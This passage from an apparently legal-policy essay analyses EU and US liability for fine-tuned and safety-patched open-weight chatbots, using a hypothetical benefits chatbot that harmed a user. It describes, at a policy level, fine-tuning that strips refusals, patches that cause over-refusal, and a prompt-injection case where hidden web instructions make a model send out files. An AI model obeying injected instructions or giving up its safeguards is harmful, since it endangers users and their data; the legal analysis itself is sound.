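This calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, that it doesn't have systemic risk, and that the author can't find or estimate its original training compute. It also leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another, which is small for short prompts. The gap is so wide that none of these assumptions matters much. Even under the Commission's formula for training, which uses a factor of six instead of two, the patch would still be about 170,000 times below the threshold.

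The official compute count could be even lower, because for models without systemic risk, the Commission includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Running prompts through a model to find a direction doesn't update the parameters, so arguably only adding the patch to the weights counts. A deployer who downloads a finished adapter hasn't done the search at all. To reach the threshold by fine-tuning the whole model, a deployer would have to train on roughly 200 billion tokens.

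### What a compute test misses

The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning that damages a model's safety. Cao and colleagues weakened an 8-billion-parameter Llama's refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,600 everyday instructions. If each example had 200 tokens and the training went through them once, this took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is roughly one two-millionth of the fallback threshold, and less than a quarter of the compute needed to find the safety direction in the example above.

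Fine-tunes for the same task can also affect safety differently. Han and Takahashi tested two versions of a small Llama that other people had trained to call software functions. One lost 1.1 points on safety and the other lost 5.7. On cyber misuse, one became 4.9 points worse than the original and the other 4.3 points better. A regulator who knew only the task and the compute could not have predicted these differences.

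A more accurate measure of compute wouldn't solve the problem, because the Commission looks for a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals may leave its knowledge unchanged and only make it more likely to provide that knowledge. That could well increase systemic risk in a frontier model, but in a small model without systemic risk, it doesn't clearly change any of the three.

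The Commission's choice of compute is practical, because a fine-tuner can estimate compute before starting, with an error margin of 30%, and doesn't need to run any tests. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explores an alternative based on changes in behaviour, assessed either directly, by comparing two models' answers or capabilities, or indirectly, through measures such as compute and data. The European Commission (2025) says that the series this study belongs to informed its guidelines. Measuring behaviour would come much closer to what matters for safety. But in results like Han and Takahashi's, the choice of AI judge could turn a gain into a loss, which suggests that fine-tuners and regulators would keep disputing the scores.

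In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risks. This seems better than using compute alone, provided the assessment is short enough for someone who publishes a fine-tune from a rented processor. The guidelines leave some room for this, since they treat the one-third threshold as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically" when they exceed that threshold.

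Below the threshold, it is unclear who must update the model's documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider still must, except perhaps where the modifier markets the model under its own name. Orrick advises providers to require reports from their licensees and reserve the right to audit them. That could work for a commercial licence, but the base developer of an open-weight model may not know who its licensees are, and restrictive terms could make it ineligible for the Act's open-source exemptions.

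### What the open-source exemptions cover

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation for authorities or the information for companies building on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, and the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

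To qualify for the exemptions, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission would disqualify a licence that bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The Llama licences, which require the very largest companies to ask Meta for separate permission, appear to fail this condition. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. It is less clear that a developer could keep the exemptions while requiring every user to run a guard model or test each fine-tune.

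Deployers need the base developer's test results but aren't entitled to the full documentation. However, an open-source developer must publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations, along with whatever people need to build it into a system. A careful developer could include a warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals, but the guidelines don't specifically call for one.

A separate exemption covers whole AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. It wouldn't cover the benefits company's chatbot. The company uses open components, but it offers the chatbot as a branded service and hasn't released it under an open-source licence.

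### High-risk systems

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a deployer to test a patch when the system is high-risk. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits. Their providers must manage risks, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Because providers must show that the finished system meets these requirements, they would have to test any patch as part of it. Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant would probably have failed such a test, because its patch restored general refusals but left it giving discriminatory reasons for loan decisions.

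These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that believes the system has become dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider, but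 generally has to cooperate with the new one and share information.

A safety patch could be a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. "Affects" may not mean only "worsens". Even if it does, a patch that reduces harmful answers can also make a system less accurate. A company that rushes out an unplanned patch after an incident might therefore have to repeat its assessment, which gives it a reason to delay the patch. Providers can largely avoid this problem by describing in the initial assessment which kinds of patch they expect to add and how they'll test them. A deployer who bought the system should ask the provider to do this before adding its own patch.

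Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical help they will give. It exempts those who offer components to the public under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company selling an adapter for a high-risk system would therefore need such an agreement, but a research group that released the same adapter under an open-source licence would not.

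The benefits chatbot is probably not high-risk, because a private company runs it and it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility. It could become high-risk if a government agency hired the company to screen applications with it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives this kind of repurposing as an example of how a system can move into a higher risk tier. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission had draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, so the boundary may become clearer.

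### Duties that already apply

Under Article 50, providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this rule has applied since 2 August 2026, although other rules were postponed. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a "sufficient level" of understanding as far as they could. It would be hard to prove that the benefits company breached the new, weaker duty by not measuring its adapter's effect.

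The amendment introduced one direct legal test of safeguards. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it supplies a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent this. The measures must account for foreseeable misuse and correct reported misuse. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2026.

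A company that builds an image generator on an open-weight model therefore has to make its patch work, at least for this kind of content. The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard, and an improvement as modest as the Safety Direction Adapter's on text models would fall far short of it. It is uncertain how the ban treats an open-weight system whose filter anyone can remove by deleting a line of code. It would be strange to count that deletion as a significant technical change, but a court would have to decide.

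### Liability for a defective product

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, but it doesn't specify which tests a company must run. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on the supplier's servers, and it treats an AI system's provider as a manufacturer.

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which didn't mention software. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification "or update" after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. The Directive's text supports this for substantial modifications but not for every routine update, so this is not a good reason for a company to delay a safety patch to an older chatbot.

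EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by the same date. In March 2026, Gibson Dunn had found published proposals only in Germany and the Netherlands. By May, Cleary Gottlieb expected Germany and Italy to be broadly on time and France to be significantly late (*The New EU Product Liability Reform*, 2026). France took more than ten years to adopt the previous directive. A directive generally doesn't create duties between private parties until a country adopts it, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under the existing law. Cleary Gottlieb expects French courts to interpret that law in light of the new rules.

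Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Posting it on a public repository doesn't make it commercial. A hobbyist's fine-tune or a university's adapter would usually be exempt, if courts accept that weights published without training data are open-source software. A large company's free model is a harder case, because a free product can still be commercial. The company might release its weights to attract cloud customers, for example.

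The exemption protects the maker of the free component but not the company that uses it. If a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product and the software is defective, the injured person can claim from that manufacturer. Contract terms can't remove this right. So a deployer who attaches one stranger's free adapter to another's free fine-tune is liable to its users for defects in either. The deployer is the only one of the three who chose the combination and could test it, which makes the rule less harsh than it seems.

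A company that sells a patch would be more exposed to liability than one that gives it away. The injured person could sue the seller as the manufacturer of a defective component, alongside the deployer, and recover the full amount from either. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the Directive's example of a smoke alarm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. Missing a single harmful request wouldn't prove a patch defective, because nobody can reasonably expect a patch to stop every harmful answer. But courts also consider how a manufacturer presents its product, so advertising an adapter as suitable for any fine-tune would raise the standard it has to meet.

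### Two meanings of substantial modification

Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law doesn't set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, and if it also changes the nature of a hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

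This test does not depend on compute. A brief fine-tune that removes a model's refusals could qualify because it increases the risk, even though it would fall below the Commission's compute threshold. The fine-tuner might argue that the base developer foresaw the change, since developers who release weights generally expect people to fine-tune them. A court would then have to decide whether the developer needed to foresee fine-tuning in general or the loss of refusals in particular.

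A patch that only makes a model safer shouldn't count, because it doesn't meet the second condition. A patch whose side effects create a new hazard might count, for example if an adapter made a chatbot refuse to answer someone who had accidentally taken too many tablets and wanted to know whether to call an ambulance.

Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that a modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. That would make sense under their own risk-based test. Under the Commission's one-third threshold, however, nearly every fine-tuner would avoid being treated as a manufacturer, including people who deliberately strip out refusals. Fortunately, the Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so courts don't have to adopt the threshold.

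### Failing to supply a fix

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of updates that were necessary for safety and within its control. The Directive makes the manufacturer liable when a missing update of this kind causes covered harm, but it doesn't create a general duty to supply updates.

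The drafters mainly had security flaws in mind, judging by the explanatory text, but the article refers to safety in general. The article clearly matters for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, because the company can change the model at any time. If it learns that its chatbot gives out dangerous medical advice and leaves it running, it can't rely on the state of the product at launch. Adding a patch afterwards isn't an admission of a defect, since the existence of a better version doesn't in itself make the old one defective.

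A base developer's liability is less certain, because the explanatory text excludes liability where installing the fix is beyond the manufacturer's control. A developer that publishes a fix therefore has a good defence against claims from users of old copies. The defence is much weaker if the developer supplied the model commercially, knows about a serious defect and could correct it, but does nothing.

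### Could the Cyber Resilience Act make companies share patches?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, contains a duty that seems to fit safety patches well. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The manufacturer must also address the vulnerability and, if it has developed a fix, share the relevant code or documentation with that party. Under the Act as adopted, this duty starts in December 2027.

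The Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which covers only some unsafe model behaviour. If an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and make a model send out a customer's files, the model has a security flaw, and a manufacturer that trained an adapter to stop this would arguably have to offer it to the model's maintainer. Careless medical advice doesn't qualify, because the person asking isn't attacking anything. Lost refusals are a less clear case. They make jailbreaks easier, but a regulator would probably want to see a threat to a computer system or its users' data, not just an answer the developer would have preferred the model to withhold.

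The Act also covers products such as apps and devices, and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not a stand-alone website. It therefore probably wouldn't apply to the benefits chatbot, even if someone found a real security flaw in it. For products the Act does cover, Cleary Gottlieb points out that breaking the Act's safety requirements can lead a court to presume the product was defective.

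### The benefits chatbot

Suppose the benefits company operates in an EU country that has adopted the Directive and launches its chatbot after 9 December 2026. The user who was hospitalised after following the chatbot's schedule for her heart tablets wants compensation.

| Party | Likely role under the AI Act | Likely position under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Provider of the model | Possible defendant if it released the model commercially |
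| Fine-tuner | None as a model provider, being far below the compute threshold | Excluded if the fine-tune was non-commercial open-source software |
| Research group | None as a model provider | Excluded on the same condition |
| Benefits company | Provider and deployer of the chatbot | Manufacturer, answerable for the whole chatbot |

The AI Act does little to help her. The company may not have broken any of the Act's rules if the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. Her injury could count as a serious incident under the Act, since the definition includes serious harm to a person's health. But only providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk have to report such incidents, so the authorities might first hear of the case from the press.

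She has a much better claim under the Directive, which covers personal injury. She must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, given the needs of the product's intended users. People waiting for late benefit payments will foreseeably ask how to make food, money and medicine last. The engineers' comparison would also help her, because the original model declined to give a schedule. If her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to make the company hand over that evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

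The company might argue that she followed bad information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. It could cite a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But unlike a newspaper printing a tip, the chatbot composed its answer to her question, and the Directive explicitly covers software that causes damage when it runs. She seems to have the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on it under the new law.

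The company's other defences look weak. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the court would judge that against the most advanced knowledge available, and testing the model with medical questions before and after the patch would probably have revealed the problem. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't be enough, because warnings don't make a defective product safe. The court could reduce her compensation if she was also negligent, for example by ignoring clear advice from her pharmacist.

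Her claim depends on the kind of harm she suffered. If the chatbot had given her the wrong deadline and she had lost three months of benefits, the Directive would not have helped, since it excludes purely financial loss. It also doesn't cover discrimination without other harm. For either, she would have needed a claim under national contract or negligence law, or some other rule.

After paying her, the company could try to recover the money from the others. The Directive gives it no claim against the fine-tuner or the research group if their work was non-commercial. It could pursue a commercial base developer, but that developer would point out that its model still declined to give the schedule when it was released. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model for this kind of comparison. National negligence law might still allow a claim against the research group, particularly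 if it knew that its adapter failed on some fine-tunes and did not disclose this. Here the group reported its results accurately, so the company would probably bear the whole loss.

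## Who would be liable in the United States?

In the United States, the user who ended up in hospital would again have her best claim against the benefits company, but it would be harder to win than under the new European rules. Congress has not made companies strictly liable for defective AI, so she would rely mainly on her state's tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Courts have only begun to apply tort law to chatbots, and none seems to have ruled yet on an open-weight model that one party fine-tuned and an unrelated party patched.

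Two proposals would change her position. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, could make the company pay for the mistakes of developers a court can't reach. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would put more of the liability on the base developer. It is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

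### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, the user would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. The facts favour her because the engineers knew that fine-tuning can weaken refusals but never compared the model with and without the adapter. The company might reply that few deployers run such a comparison, but a court can find an industry's common practice careless. The company might also argue that she should have asked a pharmacist. In most states that would reduce her compensation without defeating her claim.

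Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but she would have to show that the chatbot is a "product" and that it was defective. For a design defect, many states expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written by lawyers who defend companies, predicts that AI cases will depend on evidence of feasible alternatives.

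The original model's refusal to give a schedule is evidence of this kind, though the company could answer that the original was worse at explaining benefits. A more convincing alternative would be the same fine-tune with a guard model that catches medical advice, as long as the guard didn't block many ordinary questions.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger. According to Arnold & Porter, these claims often depend on how visible a warning is, when it appears and how often, not just on whether the terms of service contain one. A message that appears whenever somebody mentions medicine might therefore help the company much more than a line in the benefits website's terms.

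The research group did not warn the company about untested models, but the group has a good defence against strict liability, which generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. It could still be liable for negligence. In many states, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable if another person reasonably relies on it and somebody is foreseeably hurt. The group would be at risk if it had wrongly advertised its adapter as suitable for any fine-tune, but it accurately reported three tests, so a negligence claim against it would be much weaker.

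She might also argue that by publishing a safety patch, the group took on a duty to protect people who use patched models. Claimants have tried a similar argument against AI companies that advertise their safety work. Arnold & Porter expect its success to depend on how specific the promise was and whether anyone relied on it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on these questions came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that such claims could succeed.

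The defendants argued that a chatbot is a service, not a product. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.

This distinction makes the benefits user's claim harder, because she was hurt by following the words of an answer. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The same court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product. She would probably have a stronger case if she argued that the company launched a chatbot with an untested adapter and nothing to check answers about medicine, rather than that the medical advice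 was wrong.

Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. A user who sued over a failed safeguard, for example, could hardly prove the failure without pointing to what the chatbot told her.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and doing so created the defect that caused the harm. Showing only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have met either test. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied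 computing infrastructure that the chatbots depended on. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making any part of the app.

A base developer that publishes weights supplies the actual component, not just a similar technology, but it usually takes no part in building the finished product. The user would therefore have to show that the base model was defective when released, which is difficult because the original model refused to give the schedule. She could make the new legal argument that refusals are defective if a little harmless fine-tuning can remove them.

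Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for what they build, which would push developers to keep their models to themselves. This is a real danger for open-weight models, but the ruling doesn't go that far. It relied on allegations that Google was closely involved with Character.AI, whereas a developer that only posts its weights for download isn't closely involved with the deployers who use them.

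Garcia settled in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As a result, no appeals court has reviewed the trial judge's ruling, which other judges don't have to follow.

### Cases since Garcia

Companies still dispute whether a chatbot can be a product. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes a similar argument by OpenAI in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting in Florida. A court in California has consolidated product liability suits against OpenAI. The claimants accuse the company of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, the National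 Law Review reports.

Some claimants have won early rulings, but on narrower points. One federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide. The ruling concerned an overlapping case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT was defective. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let an activist sue Google for defamation over allegedly false accusations generated by its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). A defamation claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

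A free speech defense could matter more than any of these points. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say and would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence. The judge in Garcia was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. If appeals courts disagree, the benefits user could lose even with strong evidence of carelessness.

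In all these cases, the claimants are suing companies over chatbots that those companies or their close partners developed and ran. None of the cases tests how to divide responsibility among parties whose only connection is that they downloaded one another's files.

### State statutes and federal preemption

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" extends the rule to fine-tuners and patch authors. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or determine which party should pay, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. The benefits company could therefore blame the adapter's author, but it could not argue that the chatbot acted autonomously. Utah has had a similar rule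 for breaches of its consumer protection laws since 2024.

Colorado's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system as a developer. A change is substantial if it creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. This test is sensibly based on risk instead of computing power, and a patch that only reduced harmful answers wouldn't meet it. But the Act covers discrimination in important decisions such as lending, not careless medical advice. Lawmakers also postponed its start date from February 2026.

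Texas bans developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or certain other harms. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, and a company that discovers a violation through its own testing has a defence. The benefits company never intended to hurt anyone, so the ban wouldn't help the user. But the defence gives companies a reason to do the kind of testing this one skipped.

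Federal law could override, or preempt, state rules like these. States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That December, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel state tort law, and this one doesn't address liability for harm caused by AI products.

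Congress could go further. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). If such a law passed, the benefits user's position would depend on whether it overrode only laws written for AI, such as AB 316, or ordinary negligence claims too.

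### False claims about safety

A company can break federal law by overstating how safe its product is, even if nobody gets hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company that sincerely believes its patch works on every model can still break the law if it hasn't tested that claim.

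The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows how this could apply to a patch. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing and was right 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence. A company that tested an adapter on three models and sold it as suitable for any fine-tune would make much the same mistake. Quoting only an average improvement could also mislead buyers if the patch made a third of the models worse.

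The research group in the hypothetical case made no such claim, and the FTC's authority generally doesn't cover non-profit bodies. The benefits company would be at greater risk if it had called its chatbot "safety-tested" based on a few dozen questions about benefits. Even then, the injured user couldn't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce this part of it. The agency can order a company to stop, but it generally can't fine one for a first violation of section 5 alone.

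State consumer protection laws partly fill this gap. Many let individuals sue, and state attorneys general are using them too. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). On 14 October 2026, eight more states announced suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

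### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, when Durbin retires. Hawley's support for stricter AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

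Newer proposals include a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) and a House proposal to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last two wouldn't require proof of carelessness. A promise would include any important factual statement about the product, so a claim in a model card could count as one. Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which could weaken the disclaimers in open-source licences.

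The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. "Design" includes fine-tuning, and the bill does not exempt free or open-source releases. The stranger who published the fine-tune would therefore probably be a developer. The benefits company probably would be too, because it designed the finished chatbot, even though it downloaded all the parts. The research group might also be a developer if a court considered the adapter itself an AI system.

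### Would a safety patch make a deployer liable?

Under the bill, a deployer that isn't already a developer becomes liable as one if it makes a "substantial modification". This matters most to a company that only adds a patch to somebody else's complete chatbot. The change must be deliberate, must alter the system's purpose, use, function or design, and must be one the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The bill excludes any change that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk".

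Suppose an adapter makes a chatbot give fewer harmful answers but also refuse more harmless questions, as the Safety Direction Adapter did on the largest models that Han and Takahashi tested. If "solely" describes the adapter's effects, the exception doesn't apply, because the adapter also makes the chatbot less useful. The wording supports this reading, since it refers to what a change does, not what the deployer intended. But almost every patch has some side effect, so under this reading the exception would protect hardly anyone, and courts are reluctant to interpret a provision in a way that makes it pointless.

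A court could instead ask whether the deployer's only purpose was to reduce risk. That test would protect well-meaning deployers, even careless ones whose patches made the model more dangerous.

It seems better to ask whether the patch created any new risk. A deployer would keep its protection if its chatbot refused to explain a housing form, which is annoying but not usually dangerous, but would lose it if the chatbot refused to help in a medical emergency. Legislators could add this test to the bill by replacing "solely reduces" with "reduces a risk without creating or increasing another". A deployer would still have to measure how its patch affects harmless requests to know whether it was protected.

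The words "new or additional" cause a separate problem. Losing refusals in fine-tuning creates a new risk compared with the original model, so a patch that restores them fits the exception. But a patch can also address a weakness that the original model already had. The credit-risk assistant that Seth and colleagues tested hardly ever refused discriminatory requests even before fine-tuning. A patch that fixed this would reduce an old risk, and a strict court might decide that the exception didn't cover the patch.

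A patch that falls outside the exception isn't automatically a substantial modification. Most open-weight licences allow people to modify the model, so the developer has usually authorised the patch. But someone who deliberately strips out refusals could make a similar argument. Even if the licence forbids this, the developer can reasonably anticipate that some people will do it. A claimant would then have to rely on the bill's separate rule against intentional misuse.

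### When the developer is out of reach

Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act allows a deployer to be held liable to the same extent as the developer when the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If the developer is part of the case and can pay, the court must dismiss the claim against the deployer on request, unless the deployer is liable for its own conduct.

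This could matter a great deal to American companies that use foreign models, as Airbnb and DoorDash do. If one of those models was defective when released, and an American court had no jurisdiction over its developer, someone injured by the defect could recover damages from the company that used the model.

The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a US resident to receive court papers before they offer a system in the country. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but not necessarily to collect money from a company whose assets are abroad. Developers that didn't comply could not deploy their systems in the United States, but American companies would still have any weights they had already downloaded.

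Domestic developers can also become unable to pay. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, is now bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A deployer that paid in a developer's place could seek reimbursement, including legal fees, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt or impossible to sue.

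In the benefits case, section 302 would matter mainly because of the fine-tuner. The user would have to prove that the fine-tuner was liable under the bill, for example because the model was unreasonably dangerous when published. If nobody could identify the person behind the username, the company might have to pay in the fine-tuner's place. It would then have a legal right to recover the money from the fine-tuner, but it wouldn't know who that was.

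This rule could be unfair to deployers, since it makes them pay for defects they didn't cause. Small companies would suffer most, because they depend on free models and can't investigate every developer. But without the rule, the injured person would often bear the loss, and she had no say in which model the company used. A fairer version might reduce liability for deployers that tested the finished system properly.

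The bill has other drafting problems. Leake & Andersson point out that it lets claimants succeed without an alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", but doesn't define the phrase. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit began afterwards. Companies would reasonably complain that they could not have planned for rules that didn't yet exist.

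### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead treat the developer of a "frontier" base model as the manufacturer under a state's product liability law, unless the developer proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm.

The developer of an open-weight model would find it very difficult to stop being treated as its manufacturer after someone else modifies it. The modification must be one that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, which excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer knew or should have known the release would make possible. Releasing weights makes nearly every modification possible, and developers know that people strip out refusals. A base developer could therefore remain the manufacturer even of a model whose safety training somebody deliberately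 removed.

Even as the manufacturer, the developer would be liable only if the claimant proved that the model was defective and caused the harm. Courts would consider whether the model's refusals were reasonably hard to remove through fine-tuning, whether the developer tested for this before releasing the weights, and whether it documented the remaining risks for deployers. The benefits user would have a much better argument against the base developer than she has today. She could argue that the developer should have tested how well its refusals survive harmless fine-tuning and published the results.

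Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly liable. Deployers include anyone who uses a frontier model or makes it available to others, even as a hobby. The injured person could collect the full amount from any one of them, and whoever paid could then seek a share from the others. A court would divide the loss based on how much each party contributed to the harm and the defect, what each knew about the model's behaviour, and how close each was to the injury. By these measures, the benefits company should bear a large share, because it chose the combination and was the last party able to test it.

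The bill would also void any contract that makes another party in the chain cover a frontier developer's liability, such as the indemnity in the Llama licence. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use such contracts to shift liability to companies that can do little to test or safeguard the model. That is a good reason to protect small deployers, but the rule would also stop a large, expert deployer from accepting the risk in exchange for a lower price.

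The main objection to the model bill is that it would hold base developers responsible for copies they can't monitor, update or recall. Goldman's concern about the Garcia ruling applies more strongly here, since a developer could avoid much of this liability by keeping its weights private. The institute justifies the bill partly by claiming that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the information and controls that determine whether a model is safe. The claim is fair for hosted models but less so for open-weight models, because a deployer can test the weights, fine-tune them and add a guard. The base developer still knows the most about the training, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for fragile refusals that it failed to test or disclose, but not for everything people later do to the model.

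### Does the model bill cover the benefits chatbot?

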